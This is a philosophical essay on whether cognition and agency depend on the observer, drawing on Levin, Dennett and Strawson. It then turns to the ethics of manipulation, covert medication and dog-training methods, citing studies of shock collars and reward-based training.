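A realist, who thinks a system's properties don't depend on who studies it, can accept all of this. On the realist's account, the surgeon and the therapist deal with different parts of one objective situation. The surgeon treats a bone, which training can't straighten, and the therapist treats a fear, which the woman can lose through experience. Both facts hold for every observer, just as a geologist's map and a road map of the same county are both true for everyone, though they look very different.

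We can check this reply by asking each specialist about the other's problem. The therapist would agree that the leg needs a plate, and the surgeon wouldn't operate to treat a fear of spiders. They seem to disagree only when they are considering different units or have different aims.

The sedative and the gradual exposure act on the same fear in the same person, so the realist can't appeal to different parts. But the sedative wears off by morning, while the effect of exposure tends to last. The woman's aims help determine which treatment is best for her, but they don't change how long each one works.

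In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin (2023) describe a harder case for the realist, which they call *polycomputing*. A single piece of material yields the answers to several computations at once, without keeping them in separate places. Their best example is a sheet of soft and stiff particles that Bongard helped to design with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps the better designs and varies them. Someone vibrates one, both or neither of two input particles and watches a third particle for the output.

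| First input | Second input | Output at the lower frequency | Output at the higher frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | Still | Still | Still |
| Still | Vibrating | Still | Vibrating |
| Vibrating | Still | Still | Vibrating |
| Vibrating | Vibrating | Vibrating | Still |

The material computes AND, which requires both inputs, at the lower frequency and XOR, which requires exactly one, at the higher frequency. Bongard and Levin conclude that biologists should stop asking what a system is *really* computing. They also say that anything is a computer, in a given context, to the degree that treating it as one helps some observer predict and control it better than rival metaphors do.

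The material supports the first conclusion much better than the second. Expecting a single answer was a mistake, but both columns of results are facts about the particles, and an observer who reported XOR at the lower frequency would be wrong. The columns also fit together, so an observer who knew about only one would miss part of what the particles do. If still is 0 and vibrating is 1, the two outputs side by side give the sum of the inputs in binary, with 1 + 1 making 10.

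Biology has many similar cases. When Levin's group searched models of gene networks for memory, the same network showed different memories depending on which genes served as the "food", the "bell" and the response. The experimenter chooses the genes, but the network's rules determine the result. In the invented four-gene network described earlier, conditioning works with F as the food and B as the bell. It fails the other way round because B doesn't trigger the response by itself. Viewing the network differently doesn't change that.

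Bongard and Levin also point out that observers needn't be scientists. Cells exploit different features of the same process in their neighbours, and a cold parasite could warm itself with the waste heat from a computation whose result matters to something else. This is a good reason to expect one mechanism to have many functions. But the parasite gets warm whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe the heat, which supports the realist's view.

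### The highest helpful level

The Levin Lab's definition of a system's level of cognition, as the highest level that it is helpful to attribute for prediction, control or communication, can serve as the rule for combining results. For the woman with the broken leg, that level is reasoning, because reasons are the best method for at least one aim. In symbols, with the maximum taken over every aim,

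level(system, observer) = max level of *f*(system, observer, aim)

The rule no longer depends on the observer's current aim, because it counts what would help with any aim. A surgeon who only ever sets a patient's bones can therefore agree that the patient follows arguments. Under this rule, one success also outweighs any number of failures. A pigeon that learns to sort videos has shown that it can learn, however many of its other movements are simple reflexes.

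This removes most of the dependence on aims, but a little remains because somebody has to decide which aims to include. For example, a parent might find it helpful to tell a child that the kettle is cross in order to amuse the child, but the Levin Lab's list of aims doesn't include amusing children.

The lab accepts that the observer remains part of the account. It holds that a level of cognition belongs to the interactions an observer can have with a system, not to the system itself. It compares estimating another system's intelligence to taking an IQ test, because observers who don't recognise the problem a system is solving will underestimate its intelligence.

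One of the lab's own examples suggests that what a tissue can do doesn't depend on the observer. When biologists use a gene called Pax6 to make frog embryos grow extra eyes, only tissue at the front of the embryo seems able to respond. With electrical signals, almost any tissue in the embryo can make an eye, including the gut and the tail. The lab infers that a tissue's competency has no unique, objective value and is only what some observer has managed to detect. But then biologists who had only Pax6 would have been right to say that gut tissue couldn't make an eye. It is more natural to say that they were wrong, because the tissue could have made one all along, given the right signal.

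We could therefore try taking the maximum over all possible observers as well as all aims. The result would be a property of the system, but we could only know a lower limit for it. Failed attempts to deal with the system would not lower that limit, though each new method might raise it.

Choosing the highest level that helps anyone works well for gut tissue and pigeons, but not for thermostats. More skill can reveal a level that others have missed, but it can also make a level unnecessary. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that treating a thermostat as having beliefs is a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude, while engineers can understand the device without doing so. By that rule, the householder with the least mechanical aptitude would set the thermostat's level. Levin warns in his 2022 paper against attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats in a way that doesn't improve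 prediction or control, though a little such attribution might improve both for someone who knows no engineering.

The obvious fix is to count a level as helpful only if it does better than the best mechanical account anybody has. The thermostat then returns to the level of a simple goal. But people would drop to the level of clocks if an observer had a complete and effortless mechanical account of them.

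### What the Martians miss

Dennett considered such observers in *True Believers*. He was answering the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had imagined Martians so intelligent that people would seem as simple to them as thermostats seem to engineers. Looking at Wall Street, they would see only particles, and they could calculate days in advance which ink marks would record the closing share prices. They would not need to treat anybody as having beliefs.

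Does it follow that, from the Martians' point of view, we have none? Dennett thought it would be intolerable if something could be a believer for one observer but not for another, cleverer one. His answer is that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker phone in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, having predicted every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have dialled with another finger or used other words, or somebody else could have made the call, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Martians who don't see this have failed to see a real pattern in the world they are observing. (Levin told a similar story on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When someone explains a beautiful proof, a physicist standing nearby can account for every air particle between mouth and ear and still miss the proof.)

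The Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger, and so on for every alternative. They would get an endless list of cases that all have an order for 500 shares in common. A client who wants 600 only has to tell the broker. The message would work in many voices and wordings, even if the Martians could get the same result by moving particles and had no use for messages.

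This suggests a better repair to the rule, which is to order systems by the kinds of influence they respond to rather than by how much effort each kind saves. The effort a method saves depends on who is using it, so a Martian who calculates without effort would place people at the left end of the spectrum with clocks. But a few words can change the stockbroker's order and can't change the time a clock shows, whoever is observing them, so the new ordering keeps people and clocks apart even for Martians.

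In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the idea of an objective pattern more exact. He printed pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture showed five black bars. Describing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Someone who notices the bars can give the rule in far fewer bits and then list any exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one exists, even if nobody has thought of it.

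He then spoiled the bars with different amounts of noise. Suppose that a share *p* of the dots, scattered at random, are the wrong colour. By a standard result in information theory, the most economical code for the exceptions needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Dots of the wrong colour | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits saved, before paying for the rule |
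|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The pattern fades gradually and disappears at 50%. Its strength therefore comes in degrees, but it doesn't depend on who is looking. A person who sees the dots as a picture will notice the bars at once, and a person who gets the same data as a string of digits probably won't, but the bars could save both of them the same number of bits.

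Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, so anyone with enough patience can predict it perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells could run a chess program. An observer who spots this can predict the next move by thinking about chess, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This prediction is less reliable, because stray cells can drift in and break the arrangement.

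Which pattern to use depends on the observer. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, and Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only 5% of the time. Suppose Jones is wrong a third of the time and needs one minute per bet, Brown needs five minutes, and each bet wins or loses £1. In an hour, Jones makes 60 bets and gains about £20 on average, while Brown makes 12 and gains £10.80. If the bookmaker allows them only ten bets each, Jones gains about £3.30 and Brown £9. The better pattern depends on how many bets are available, even though each pattern's error rate stays the same.

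Dennett also claimed, more radically, that two accounts of one person's beliefs could predict her equally well over the years but disagree about important cases, and that there might be no deeper fact about which account was right. The choice would be up to the observer. If this happened often, it would be a serious problem for the realist. But in *True Believers* he had called such cases practically negligible for people, and trying to change someone gives us evidence that passive prediction doesn't. Suppose one therapist thinks a woman believes spiders are dangerous, and another thinks she knows they are harmless and panics anyway. Both predict that she will run out of the room when she sees one. If a conversation with a spider expert cures her, the first therapist was probably right.

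Millhouse (2021) proposes a more firmly realist test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can interpret the system that way. Anyone could read a famous chess game into the cracks in a broken shinbone, but a program that did so would have to contain the moves itself.

### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and other reinforcement learning researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every judgement about a system's agency depends on choices made by the person judging. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that deciding whether a system meets any of them requires making such a choice first.

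| Condition for agency | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What counts as inside it | A stick in someone's hand could be part of the person or part of the surroundings |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causes to include in the model | The same system can count as an agent with one set of variables and not with another |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
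| It adapts | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

The four choices make up a *reference frame*. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. They mention usefulness as a possible criterion for a good frame, but leave open how to choose one.

The term comes from physics, and Bongard and Levin also compare their view to relativity. A cup of coffee on a train is at rest for the passenger holding it and moves at 150 kilometres an hour for someone on the platform. Speed is relative, but it is not a matter of opinion, because the passenger can measure it and can work out the other person's figure by adding the speed of the train. No such conversion exists for agency. Abel and colleagues say that agent frames have yet to be defined mathematically, so for now the comparison with physics shows only that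 a relative property *can* be objective.

"Arbitrary" is also too strong. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the "goal" of setting it to 20. But if someone turns the dial to 23, only a working thermostat heats the room to 23, and that difference matters to anyone who wants a warmer room, whatever they think goals are.

Another of their examples is a well-known result about inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. A system that values every outcome equally could do anything, so that goal fits every possible behaviour. We could therefore attribute it to any system, but we have no reason to, because it predicts nothing. It would earn exactly zero on the score devised by MacDermott and colleagues, which compares goal-based predictions with a pure guess.

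Whether agency is relative to a frame is also a separate question from whether it comes in degrees. Levin defends both claims, but neither implies the other. Mass comes in degrees and is the same for everyone who measures it correctly. Whether the post office is on your left depends on which way you are facing, but it doesn't come in degrees. Abel and colleagues themselves use a yes-or-no definition of agency, but allow that someone could develop a graded one. So someone who thinks agency has a threshold could accept that it is relative to a frame, and a gradualist could deny it.

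### What an experiment can still decide

In a list of principles in his 2022 paper, Levin says that a system's position on the spectrum is an empirical question. He also says that estimates of intelligence depend on the observer and reveal as much about the observer as about the system. If the answer depends on who is asking, an experiment may seem to have nothing to test.

The best way to interact with a system depends on the observer and the aim, but once both are specified, it can be tested objectively. For example, the aim might be that people who are afraid of spiders can, after a month, stay in a room with one for ten minutes. The observers might be therapists with a certain training who spend five hours with each patient. They could randomly assign a hundred patients to gradual exposure or to discussion of the facts about spiders, and count how many in each group manage the ten minutes.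 The result might well surprise the therapists, and other people could repeat the trial. A different aim, or less experienced therapists, would need another trial, which would be just as objective.

The claim that a person is really a machine is much harder to test, and Levin is right to want to drop it. But his wording sometimes makes more depend on the observer than it needs to. The Levin Lab says that whether a human being is a machine depends on the observer and the chosen frame. Yet it defines a machine as any system with features that let others predict and manipulate its behaviour to some extent. Human beings have such features whatever frame anyone chooses, which is why anaesthesia works on them. By that definition a human being is a machine, though whether it is a good idea to treat her as one at a given time depends on the observer.

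If detecting intelligence takes intelligence, claims that a system lacks it are harder to defend than claims that it has it. Someone who thinks a hurricane can learn could respond to every failed experiment by saying that the experimenters weren't clever enough. The dispute over pea plants was somewhat similar, since Gagliano and colleagues answered the failed replication by criticising its protocol. They may have been right, but if that reply is always available, no result could count against the claim.

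Whoever makes the claim can prevent this by stating in advance who will do the training, how, for how long, and what result would count as a failure. Levin asks for part of this in his essay. He wants researchers to state, for each study, where on the spectrum they plan to approach a system, and to limit their claim to that study. A claim as narrow as "this training, in this maze, will teach peas to grow towards the fan within three days" can turn out to be false, even if someone cleverer might later teach them another way.

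## When the most effective method is not the right one

A man with high blood pressure refuses his tablets because they make him dizzy. His doctor could explain the risk of a stroke, suggest another drug and answer his objections, but this would take several appointments and might fail. His wife could instead crush a tablet into his porridge every morning. Suppose he would never taste it or find out.

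If the aim is to lower his blood pressure, the porridge is easily the best method by Levin's placing rule, because it gives more control for less effort and knowledge. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that his wife should do it. "The right way to deal with him" can mean the way that works or the way we owe it to him to use, and in this case those are different.

The most effective method can still seem wrong even when we count more of its consequences. People who discover this sort of trick stop trusting their families, so honesty may well work better over a lifetime. That is a good practical reason for honesty, but the man in the example never finds out, and his wife still seems to have wronged him.

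The best method depends on the system, the observer and the aim, but this doesn't determine which aims his wife may pursue. We could make the aim that he *decides* to take the tablets, and then only reasons would achieve it, just as only reasons could get the injured woman's consent to surgery. But we would have picked that aim to get the answer we wanted.

### Reasoning and pretending to reason

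In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) described two attitudes that people can take towards each other. He was asking whether we would have to give up blame and gratitude if it turned out that all our actions were determined, and he began with how much other people's intentions matter to us. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are all responses to the good or ill will in what somebody does. When we take the *participant attitude* towards someone, we are open to having these feelings about them.

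In the *objective attitude*, we see a person as someone to manage, cure, train or perhaps just avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. We can negotiate with someone we see this way, but Strawson thought we could "at most pretend" to reason with him.

Strawson used two kinds of excuse to show the difference. If someone treads on your hand and the excuse is "He was pushed", you have no reason to resent him for it, but you could still resent him for something else. If the excuse is "He's only a child", it suggests that resentment is the wrong response to him altogether.

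We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults. Strawson says we sometimes do so to escape the strains of involvement, to help with policy, or out of curiosity. A council that builds a speed bump takes this attitude towards drivers and does them no wrong. Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up for long towards everybody, because it would end personal relationships.

So far this is close to Levin's view that a surgeon and a psychotherapist can rightly treat the same person differently. Levin and Strawson disagree about what reasoning is. Levin treats it as the method that works best on certain systems, while Strawson holds that someone who uses arguments *only* because they work is pretending to reason.

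Suppose the man tells his doctor that he is 88 and would rather have two clear-headed years than four dizzy ones. If she is reasoning with him, she has to consider whether he is right, whereas if she was using arguments only to get him to take the tablets, she will conclude that they have failed and phone his wife.

Strawson wrote that if we could choose whether to keep the participant attitude, a rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose. McGeer (2014) reads his position as avowedly consequentialist. On that reading, the effects that ultimately matter are those of a whole way of living with other people, not those of a single interaction.

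### When influence becomes manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind with reasons. He might then charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, or get her to doubt her own judgement. All of these could count as manipulation, and philosophers have proposed three main explanations of what they have in common.

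| Manipulation is influence that... | Example | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Gets round a person's reasoning | The doctor says "90% avoid a stroke" because "10% have one" would put him off | Nagging, which he can hardly fail to notice |
| Tricks him into a faulty belief or feeling | She invents an alarming test result | Nagging again, which needn't mislead him about anything |
| Puts pressure on him, short of force | She makes it plain that she will be upset if he refuses | A lie told gently |

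(The wife's trick goes further than any of these. It doesn't influence his decision but makes it irrelevant.)

The first account becomes too broad if we loosen it to cover all non-rational influence. Graphic pictures of what smoking does can move people who learn nothing new from them, and a smart suit at an interview is poor evidence of what someone is like on other days, but neither is obviously manipulative. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, concludes that manipulation has no strict definition. He thinks we call influence manipulative when it seems apt to compare it to operating the person as a mechanism, and that this is a matter of degree.

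A method's place on the spectrum doesn't settle whether using it is manipulative. Cohen's comparison suggests that, in Levin's terms, manipulating someone means using a method from lower down the spectrum on a person who could have been given reasons. But giving an anaesthetic to a patient who has agreed to it fits that definition and isn't manipulative. Lies and guilt trips are manipulative, but they don't come from lower down. As Levin remarked on the Lex Fridman Podcast, nobody tries to make a wind-up clock feel guilty. Only a creature that can follow reasons can be taken in by bad ones, so the human end of the spectrum includes some of the least respectful methods as well as the most respectful.

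Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. If a captured terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city, an interrogator may surely play on her emotions to find it. A more common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation, which a good enough reason can outweigh. Harm can't be the whole explanation for this presumption, since manipulation sometimes benefits the person. The usual explanation is autonomy, and the argument goes roughly like this:

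1. A person who can weigh reasons can use them to decide what happens in his own life.
2. Manipulation gets round this weighing or spoils it, so in effect somebody else decides.
3. He has therefore lost something, even if the result is good for him.

An owner who hides a worming tablet in a dog's sausage is using the same trick as the porridge, with the same kindly motive. But the dog could never have considered the case for worming, so the owner hasn't taken that decision away from it. This is why someone who is open to reasons is thought to have a claim to be offered them.

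Being able to weigh reasons isn't enough to entitle someone to be persuaded by argument. Drivers can follow an argument about speed, but how fast they go past a school is not theirs alone to decide, so a speed bump doesn't take away a choice they were entitled to make. Autonomy also may not fully explain what is wrong with manipulation. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet it would still have been better to find another way. A defender of the autonomy account can reply that Irving briefly undermined her autonomy to protect it in the long run.

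### Friendship as a tool

Levin told Fridman that the ways to interact with a system range from rewiring to psychoanalysis, love and friendship. Calling friendship a tool, or putting people on the same spectrum as clocks, can sound demeaning.

Levin's remarks on the podcast suggest two replies. One is his usual demand that people test their guesses about a system. The other is his aim of relieving suffering and helping all sentient beings reach their full potential.

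The first reply deals well with the worry about clocks. Sharing a scale with a clock doesn't diminish a person, and anyone who tried to handle a friend like a clock would soon find that it doesn't work. The second reply doesn't go far enough, because the wife with the porridge also wants to relieve suffering. Protecting her husband would require a limit on methods as well as a good purpose.

Strawson argued that we stop reasoning with someone who is severely deluded because the delusion makes ordinary relationships impossible, not because we have concluded that the person's behaviour is determined. If he is right, even a complete mechanical account of a healthy adult would be no reason to stop reasoning with her.

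### Sausage or shocks

Nobody can offer a dog reasons, but we can owe it other things, so an owner isn't free to use whatever training works. A piece of sausage and a shock collar belong at the same place on Levin's spectrum, since both change behaviour through its consequences, but the choice between them matters a great deal to the dog.

China, Mills and Cooper (2020), in *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, compared the obedience of dogs trained with and without the collars. They studied 63 dogs, most of which had been chasing sheep, other animals, cars or joggers. Three groups of 21 had up to 150 minutes of training over five days. Every dog wore either a working collar or a dummy so that the people scoring the videos couldn't tell the groups apart.

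| | Shock collar | Same trainers, no shocks | Reward-focused trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed "come" at the first command | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Obeyed "sit" at the first command | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Disobeyed "come" | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

The reward-focused group did best at responding the first time, and the differences in disobedience could easily be due to chance. But the reward-focused dogs had different trainers and worked in spring, while the others trained in winter with snow on the ground. The first two columns make a fairer comparison, because China and colleagues allocated those dogs at random and both groups had the same trainers. The shocks brought no clear benefit in that comparison. The dogs' response rates also didn't change significantly between the first day and the last, so the study may be a better measure of how well each group of trainers handled dogs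 than of how much the dogs learned.

Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, tested chasing and got a very different result. They took dogs that reliably chased a fast-moving lure and randomly assigned them to shocks or to one of two kinds of training with food, all with the same two trainers. The shocked dogs stopped chasing within two sessions and left the lure alone in the first three tests, while the dogs trained with food never stopped. In a final test in an unfamiliar arena, however, 67% of the shocked dogs chased the lure again. Both trainers also used shock collars in their ordinary work, and a few short sessions may not be enough for training with food to stop dogs from chasing a lure.

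The best evidence on welfare comes from *Does training method matter?* (Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues, 2020), a study of 92 dogs at seven training schools in Porto. The researchers counted how often the dogs licked their lips, a sign of stress, in the first 15 minutes of a session. Dogs did so an average of 55.9 times at schools that relied mainly on methods such as leash jerks and shocks, 17.8 times at schools that used some of these, and 4.1 times at schools that used none. Cortisol, a stress hormone, averaged 0.26 micrograms per decilitre of saliva after training in the first group and 0.13 in the last, although the levels at home were similar (0.15 and 0.13). The owners chose the schools, so the dogs also differed in age and breed, but that seems unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference in lip-licking.

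Their claim that harsh training makes dogs "pessimistic" is weaker. Each dog learned that a bowl on one side of a room held food and a bowl on the other side didn't, and then saw bowls placed in between. An optimistic dog should run to these quickly. Dogs from the harshest schools were slower to reach the bowls in general, with no sign that the in-between positions slowed them more. They may have been more cautious in a strange room. Johnson and Wynne saw few signs of stress in any of their groups, apart from yelps when dogs were shocked.

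Owners can therefore teach "come" and "sit" without choosing between what works and what is kind, but they may have to choose when training a dog not to chase. New Zealand requires dogs to be trained to avoid kiwi before they may enter the birds' habitat, and trainers do this by shocking dogs that touch stuffed or frozen kiwi. Johnson and Wynne report that only 12.7% of dogs tested a year later showed any interest in the kiwi. Whether the shocks are justified depends on how much they hurt, whether a lead would do instead, and how much they protect the kiwi.

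### Giving the dog credit

Vicki Hearne, a poet and philosopher who also trained dogs and horses, thought that people get more out of animals by crediting them with more. In *Adam's Task*, Hearne (1986) describes working her horses in the morning and going to the local university for lunch. She noticed that good trainers talked about animals in human and moral terms, saying, for example, that a mare was worried about her foal or that a dog loved its work. People at the university spent a lot of time curing students of such talk. Hearne came to think that talking this way was part of why good trainers could do so much more with animals than academic psychologists could.

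This way of talking might plausibly help because a trainer who thinks a dog is trying to understand will look for what confused it, while one who thinks of it as a bundle of reflexes may just repeat the signal. But Hearne was relying on experience, not a controlled comparison, and skilled trainers may talk this way because they already know animals well.

Hearne gives the example of Clever Hans, a German cart horse whose owner believed he could answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans was actually reading tiny changes in the questioner's breathing and eyebrows. The owner was wrong about what the horse understood, but by treating him as a pupil he brought out a skill that nobody had suspected. This supports Hearne's advice, because it shows that giving an animal too much credit can get results, but those results don't prove that the animal deserved the credit.

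Hearne also thought that real authority over an animal requires a willingness to obey it. A handler who sends a dog to track a lost child, for example, has to follow where it leads. She calls commanding without this willingness "force and guile". But crediting a dog with understanding doesn't settle whether to train it with food or shocks, because an owner who thinks the dog knows the rule may also think it deserves to be punished for breaking it.

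### Does more agency bring stronger claims?

If agency comes in degrees, perhaps moral claims do too. We already treat children this way: a four-year-old may choose her pyjamas, a fourteen-year-old should have a say in her operation, and an adult makes the final decision about hers. If the claim to be offered reasons rests on the ability to follow them, and that ability grows gradually, it would be odd for the claim to appear all at once. Levin's complaint about the word "adult" applies here too. Strawson admitted that his two attitudes were "crude dichotomies", and parents of a seven-year-old often reason with her and manage her in the same conversation.

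We don't think cleverer adults have stronger moral claims, even if those claims rest on a capacity that comes in degrees. A professor of logic follows arguments better than most of her neighbours, but a doctor would wrong them just as much by lying to them as by lying to her. The philosopher John Rawls compared this kind of equality to that of points inside a circle. Some are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it.

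Moral claims also rest on different capacities. A newborn baby can't follow any argument and is far worse than a chess computer at reaching difficult goals, but it is wrong to hurt the baby, and nobody can hurt the computer. If moral claims rose with skill at reaching goals, the computer would have a stronger claim than the baby. And if each thermostat had a billionth of a person's claim, and claims added up, two billion thermostats would outweigh a person.

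A gradualist can avoid these results by basing each moral claim on a specific capacity and accepting that some things lack that capacity entirely. The claim not to be hurt would then depend on being able to suffer, and the claim to be offered reasons would depend on being able to weigh them. This seems right, but it means that a general level of agency hardly matters to how we should treat something. We would object to the shock collar because it hurts the dog, and to the porridge because the man could have decided for himself. Neither objection requires knowing how far apart the dog and the man are on the spectrum.

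Even where a capacity comes in degrees, there is a practical reason to give everyone above some modest level the same claim. With a sliding scale, somebody has to do the grading, and that will often be the person who wants to get round the other's objections. For example, the wife with the porridge would probably have graded her husband's capacity as low.
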